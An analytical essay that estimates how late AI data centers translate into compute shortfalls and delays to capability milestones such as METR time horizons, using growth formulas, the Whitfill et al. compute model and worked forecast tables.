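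Companies can move chips to whichever hall is ready, which partly offsets these problems. Suppose 70 percent of the chips and 70 percent of the powered halls are ready on time. If every batch of chips has to wait for its own hall, 49 percent of the clusters start on time. If any chip can go into any finished hall, up to 70 percent do. A company with many sites will be closer to the second case. AI labs can also rent a site that is already running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That gave Anthropic compute sooner but didn't add any to the world's total. Moving chips doesn't help if powered halls are scarce everywhere, or if the spare hall lacks the liquid cooling the racks need.

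### From a shortfall to a delay

A shortfall in gigawatts is easier to interpret as months of delay. Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of a year, and companies promise another 10 by the end. If 40 percent of the new capacity is late, the year ends with 16 gigawatts instead of 20. The total is only 20 percent below plan because the first 10 gigawatts are still running. If the plan was to double capacity over the year at a steady growth rate, the total should have reached 16 gigawatts after log₂(1.6), or 0.68 years, so the buildout is 0.32 years behind, or about four months.

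Converting from gigawatts to compute changes the percentage shortfall more than the delay. If the old capacity holds 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt and the new capacity holds 1.2 million, the plan was for 21 million and the result is 16.2 million, 23 percent less. But because planned compute grows 2.3-fold in the year, the delay is still just under four months.

The delay also stays the same if companies are equally late every year. Suppose the missing 4 gigawatts open in the second year, when companies promise another 20 gigawatts and 40 percent of those are late too. The total is then 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 gigawatts instead of 40, which is again 20 percent below plan and four months behind. This is a one-off delay, which moves the whole curve to later dates without changing its growth rate.

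Even if the missing 40 percent never opened, the delay would level off at almost nine months. The total would be 28 gigawatts instead of 40 after two years and 52 instead of 80 after three, and it would gradually approach 60 percent of the plan. This limit holds only if promised capacity keeps doubling every year.

The general formula is short. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

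C(t) = C₀ × g^t

If everything arrives d years late, compute at the same date is C₀ × g^(t−d). Dividing this by the planned amount gives

share of planned compute = g^(−d)

If compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, a six-month delay leaves 2.2^(−0.5), or 67 percent, of the compute planned for any given date, a loss of about a third. The table shows the loss for some other cases.

| Growth per year | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
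|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 3 times | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 4 times | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The growth rate has to match the thing being forecast. World AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled, so the same six months would cost OpenAI a larger share. The formula also works in reverse, with

d = ln(planned / actual) / ln(g)

A projection based on chip sales has to be shifted three to six months later to represent running compute, even if every chip ships on time. This is because chips take time to go into operation after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If compute triples each year, a lag of one quarter between sale and operation would mean that 15 million were running, and a lag of two quarters would mean 11.5 million. Using actual quarterly sales, Epoch AI gets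 about 16 million and 12 million.

Delays usually vary between projects, so using the average delay in the formula slightly overstates the loss. If half of the capacity is on time and half is a year late, the average delay is six months. With growth of 2.2 times a year, the total is 73 percent of plan, but the formula gives 67 percent for a six-month delay. The formula also assumes that buyers install nothing else while they wait, so the loss is smaller if they install older chips.

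### Edelman and Ho on longer lead times

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argued that delays will grow as AI companies get bigger. A company that needs a few thousand GPUs can rent them within days, but one that needs millions may have to wait for new data centers, power plants and eventually fabs. Their estimates of the lead times were:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
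|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time rises by about four and a half years over the four tenfold increases from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly one year for each.

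A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself, because a company can order early. The argument also depends on the claim that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, but will pay for a smaller one, wait to see whether it earns money, and then decide on the next. The longer each increase takes to build, the longer investors wait for that evidence.

Edelman and Ho started from about $15 billion worth of compute at OpenAI, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They estimated that longer lead times would move the date to around 2035.

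The five-year delay looks too large at first. Going from a $15 billion cluster to a $1 trillion one is a 67-fold increase in cost, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At 2.2 times a year, that takes 5.3 years, from mid-2025 to late 2030. Allowing one year of delay for each tenfold increase adds only 1.8 years, so the $1 trillion cluster would arrive in 2032 or 2033.

The 2035 date makes sense if the extra time applies to every round of investment. Suppose that each 2.2-fold increase is one round, and that a round takes one year at $15 billion. After x tenfold increases, a round takes 1 + x years. A tenfold increase contains 1/log₁₀(2.2), or 2.92, rounds, so the total time for X tenfold increases is

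T = 2.92 × (X + X²/2)

For X = 1.82, this gives about 10.2 years, which puts the date in the second half of 2035. Lengthening the rounds in steps instead of continuously gives late 2034. This reconstruction fits their remark that the delays accumulate, though they may have calculated the date another way.

On this reading, the effect is a slowdown, because the growth rate keeps falling. At $150 billion, a round takes two years and growth falls to about 1.5 times a year. At $1 trillion, growth is about 1.3 times a year.

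The result depends heavily on the extra time per tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho wrote that it could be four months instead of eight, although their main estimate was a year. In the reconstruction, eight months gives a date in 2034 and four months gives 2032. They also wrote that the effect could be weaker because investors might learn to judge returns before a model is deployed, and because companies can shorten lead times, as xAI did with its first Colossus cluster, or apply for permits before they have funding. Their argument applies to a lab's whole stock of compute, so the lab could keep scaling up its largest training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share.

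The estimate of four to five years for a new fab may be too long. Edelman and Ho based it mainly on American fabs, but most of TSMC's new capacity is still in Taiwan, where it built Fab 18 in 27 months. TSMC also builds for all its customers together, so no single lab has to decide on a fab and then wait for it.

OpenAI's spending shows no slowdown so far. Its compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. In the reconstruction, first-year growth should have fallen from 2.2 times to about 2.0. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, since Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Dividing by 1.3 to adjust for this still leaves growth of about 2.4 times. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about three times the level a year earlier.

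This is weak evidence against Edelman and Ho, because the budget is a plan and the effect they describe is small in the first year. The difference should be obvious by mid-2028, when the old trend would give OpenAI about $160 billion worth of compute and the reconstruction about $84 billion. Investors' behavior is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI agreed with Broadcom on 10 gigawatts of chips through 2029 before the first rack was running, so it doesn't seem to be waiting for returns after each round of investment. But such deals can shrink if the returns disappoint.

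Growth at the top labs may also slow because their share of the world's compute can't keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent after five years. Their growth would have to slow to the pace of total chip production well before then. A forecaster who extends OpenAI's trend past about 2028 should check what share of the world's chips it implies.

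### How earlier compute forecasts turned out

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, based its estimates on the output of chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers instead of adding up announced data centers. It projected 18 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

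His forecast for the first date was close. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, slightly more than he expected. But only 12 to 16 million were running, so his forecast was two to six months early as an estimate of usable compute. He also expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year from about 460,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which implies about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million.

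The forecast for the end of 2026 may be too low. Epoch AI expected the world's compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring total sales to between 40 and 60 million.

Dean seems to have been less accurate about power. He forecast 15 gigawatts for AI data centers at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031 estimates about 30 at the start of 2026. The two figures may not cover the same sites, but he was probably too optimistic about efficiency. His totals imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI's actual fleet. Someone who used his ratio to convert gigawatts into chips would have overestimated OpenAI's compute by about 30 percent.

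*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the scenario's creators, found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It also found that compute growth was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. So late data centers don't explain much of the gap between the scenario and reality in 2025.

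Epoch AI's projections for individual sites are a harder test because each has a date. The table compares its June 2026 projections with its estimates at the end of November for the six sites it had expected to be the largest by then.

| Site | Projected in June | Estimated in November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
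| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million | under 0.77 million |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 0.82 million | 0.82 million, or about 0.3 million by AWS's account |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |

The projected total was much more accurate than some of the individual projections. Colossus 2 had a third more compute than projected and Prometheus almost a quarter less, but all six sites together were at most 14 percent short. If AWS's account of New Carlisle is right, the total shortfall was between 10 and 23 percent, which is still less than three months of growth at the recent pace.

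Dates further ahead moved more. In the year after November 2025, Epoch AI moved its completion date for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a slip of about eight months. Estimates can also change within a few months. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight site in Texas to start up that month, but by September it had moved the start to mid-December. Over the same three months, it moved an expansion of Google's New Albany site earlier, from December to August.

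## How a compute delay affects a capability forecast

A six-month delay to compute will probably delay AI capabilities by less than six months, because researchers keep improving algorithms in the meantime and AI companies can divert compute from other uses. A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute could delay capabilities by years. To estimate how either would change the date forecast for a capability, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that grows fairly steadily and an estimate of how much of that growth depends on compute.

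### METR's time horizon

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

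p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds on half of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

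From 2019 to 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth each year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some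 of the past growth in horizons may therefore have come from this easier range.

Since May 2026, when it published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), suggests that the problem remains.

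### A model that ties the horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that converts compute growth into horizon growth. It starts from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train an AI, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the training compute. The second equation describes research:

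dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much the search speeds up when experimental compute increases.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when A^β grows more slowly. As a result, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, usually within months.

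Both OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at roughly constant rates. For both to be true in this model, F has to be a power law, meaning that each doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the exponent of the power law. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other. "Halving" here applies to the logarithm, so compute that used to quadruple each year would now double.

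Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by about 7.7. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8 and better algorithms a factor of 2.7, so algorithms account for nearly half the gain in this model. The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, which is contestable.

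They tested the first equation on two families of open AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so C varies while A stays fixed. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation around each family's average, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, far more than is efficient for the smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95 percent.

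This is decent evidence that bigger training runs produce longer horizons, although Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. It doesn't test the second equation, because nobody's algorithms changed. The historical trends can't show whether that equation is right either. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year, so researchers could have driven the progress that is attributed to experiments in the model. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, if hiring continued as before.

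The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. An AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had kept growing at the old rate. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer, and even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

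The model's dates are probably too late. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. An AI that had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.5 months. The model is more useful for estimating the length of a delay than for dating the milestone.

### One-off delay or slowdown

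Suppose a milestone is four doublings away and each doubling takes seven months, so it should arrive in 28 months. If all compute arrives six months late but then grows as fast as planned, in the model the milestone arrives after 34 months. If the growth rate of compute halves permanently, each doubling takes 14 months and the milestone arrives after 56. The table shows how the delay depends on the distance to the milestone.

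| Change to compute | One doubling away | Four doublings | Eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 28 | 56 |
| Six months late | 13 | 34 | 62 |
| Growth halved for one year | 13 | 34 | 62 |
| Slip grows by a month every year | 7.6 | 30.5 | 61 |
| Growth halved for good | 14 | 56 | 112 |

The second and third rows are the same because a year at half speed loses six months of progress. A temporary slowdown also looks the same as a permanent one in its first year, so a forecaster needs evidence about the cause. A slowdown caused by a late substation ends once the substation opens, but the growing lead times that Edelman and Ho describe could roughly halve growth permanently.

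In this model, a six-month compute delay postpones a capability milestone by at most six months. Researchers can still run experiments on the chips they have, so algorithms keep improving even while compute isn't growing. The postponement is shorter for nearer milestones.

The horizon on any given date can still be far below plan. A six-month delay leaves it at 55 percent of the planned level if it doubles every seven months, and at 30 percent if it doubles every 3.5 months. That gap matters to anyone who expects a particular capability by a fixed date. To forecast when the capability will arrive, it is enough to add the delay to the original date.

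The effect also takes time to show. Training a large model takes several months, and testing and release add more time, so a cluster that opens late in the spring may not affect public AI systems until the winter.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

If algorithms improve without much help from compute, late data centers matter less than the model implies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this view some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer, in a post quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

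Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are high but uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5 times a year from their own data, with a range of about 2 to 37.

Sixfold annual algorithmic progress would greatly reduce the delay if it doesn't depend on compute. Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so that effective compute, A × C, grows 27-fold. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, compute would grow 2.1 times a year and effective compute 12.7-fold, which is 77 percent of its original logarithmic rate. The milestone that was 28 months away would take 36 months instead of 56.

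OpenAI has published data that seem to point the same way. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an AI learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Under the standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should reduce loss by less and less, so better algorithms or data are a natural explanation of the faster fall.

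An apparent sharp acceleration could also be a return to normal after a stall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. The data fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss.

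The loss data are also weak evidence about capability. The speed-up is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and two broad indexes of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that AIs also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage in which an AI practices tasks and is rewarded for success, greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

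The best reply to the case for algorithms is that finding them takes compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 100,000 H100s for a month at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is only 6 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the final run is a small part of research compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that it is a tenth. Labs can release strong AIs from modest training runs because they have spent much more compute finding out what works.

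Many improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public methods from 2019 to 2025 in small runs of up to 10^19 operations. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, which together make about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is well below the estimates for frontier AI. One would expect such a gap if many gains need scale, though the test also left out everything after pretraining. Davidson thinks the effect is small over short periods, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at whatever scale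 they have reached.

So Kaplan's claim and the model can both be largely right. If compute growth halted, algorithmic progress would continue at first but would probably slow within a year or two.

### Did capability follow compute in 2026?

Data centers fell behind their promised dates in 2026, but compute still grew quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about as fast as in earlier years, and worldwide compute grew perhaps somewhat slower. The model therefore predicts that capabilities grew about as fast as before, or slightly slower.

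This is close to what happened across the industry as a whole. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, kept rising in 2026 at the faster rate it had reached in 2024.

Anthropic doesn't fit as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, because it now does much of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

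In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and each lab sped up only once. Anthropic was also adding compute in 2026, including all of Colossus 1, but nobody can say how much of the acceleration that explains without public data on its research compute over time.

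The 2024 acceleration is harder to reconcile with a constant ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent increase in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024, and a 40 percent increase in the growth rate of METR's horizon to October 2024. The growth of OpenAI's compute did not speed up comparably. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. That suggests a new training method caused the acceleration, which a constant ratio can't describe. A compute slowdown could still cut the new, faster rate in proportion.

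AI that does research could weaken the link further. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if more AI labor has already doubled the pace, compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists believed, though it could become one later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Whitfill and colleagues' model explicitly excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, but Whitfill has since worked on a model that includes AI's contribution to research (listed in METR's *Notes* under July 2026). However, AI that does research also needs chips, so a company short of compute will be able to run less of it.

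On balance, 2026 is evidence against the strictest version of the model, but only weak evidence that compute delays don't matter, because compute growth never fell far enough to test that.

### Taking compute from other uses

When a cluster is late, an AI company can protect its final training runs and experiments by using fewer chips to serve customers. It can limit how much each customer uses, send free users to a smaller AI model, raise prices or postpone a product that needs a lot of compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it offered the model only to its highest-paying subscribers at first because it had run out of GPUs.

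Suppose a company planned to have 100 units of compute, with 60 for research and training and 40 for customers, but a late data center leaves it with 80. It can keep all 60 for research and training by halving the customers' share. If its compute triples every year, the 20 percent shortfall is equivalent to a 2.4-month delay, which this reallocation keeps from affecting research. Cutting off every customer would offset a delay of at most 5.6 months. Reallocation can therefore absorb much of a one-off delay but not a lasting slowdown, because the company would soon have no customer compute left to reallocate.

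An AI developer can also move compute within research. If the final training run uses a tenth of research compute and experiments use the rest, moving a ninth of the experiments' compute to the final run doubles it. The next AI then comes out on time or better, but algorithmic progress slows later.

When compute is short, companies sometimes take it from research to serve customers, whose revenue pays for the next data center. OpenAI limited the use of its image generator when it became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had also borrowed compute from research. A company that depends on revenue growth to raise money may well do the same in another shortage.

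The first signs of a compute shortage that outsiders see are often tighter usage limits and postponed products. If these last more than a few months, the company can probably do little more to keep the shortage from slowing its research.

### A worked forecast

The disagreement about algorithms comes down to one number, the sensitivity s, which is the share of capability growth that rises and falls with compute growth. If compute grows at a fraction k of its planned rate, again in logarithms, capability grows at this fraction of its own planned rate:

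1 − s × (1 − k)

The basic model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a sensitivity of 1, and their version with researchers gives about 0.9. The sensitivity is close to 0.5 if algorithms improve sixfold a year without needing more compute. A value of 0.2 would be plausible if AI systems did most of the research and found ways to do it with few experiments.

If compute stays on plan and each doubling takes seven months, the milestone four doublings away from December 2026 arrives in April 2029. For the six-month delay, k is 0 for six months and then returns to 1.

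| Sensitivity to compute | Compute six months late | Compute growth halved for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2029 (34 months) | August 2031 (56 months) |
| 0.5 | July 2029 (31 months) | January 2030 (37 months) |
| 0.2 | May 2029 (29 months) | July 2029 (31 months) |

Forecasts using the three sensitivities differ by only five months for a six-month delay, so a forecaster does not need to settle the argument about algorithms. That argument matters much more if growth halves, because the forecasts then differ by more than two years. A sensitivity of 0.5 is a reasonable central value for the next year or two. Further ahead, a value closer to 1 is safer if people still do most of the research, because the algorithms that can be found with today's compute will eventually run out.

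Two adjustments reduce the one-off delay before the sensitivity is applied. As with a compute trend, only delays beyond the usual ones count. Reallocation can then remove another two or three months. If a company absorbs 2.4 months of a six-month delay through reallocation, the remaining 3.6 months delay capability by 1.8 months at a sensitivity of 0.5.

The doubling time affects the forecast more than any of these compute slowdowns. At 3.5 months per doubling instead of seven, the same milestone arrives in February 2028 with compute on plan, 14 months earlier. The six-month delay in compute still delays the milestone by as many months as before, and the halving of growth delays it by half as many. A forecaster with limited time should therefore settle on a doubling time before working out the effect of late data centers.
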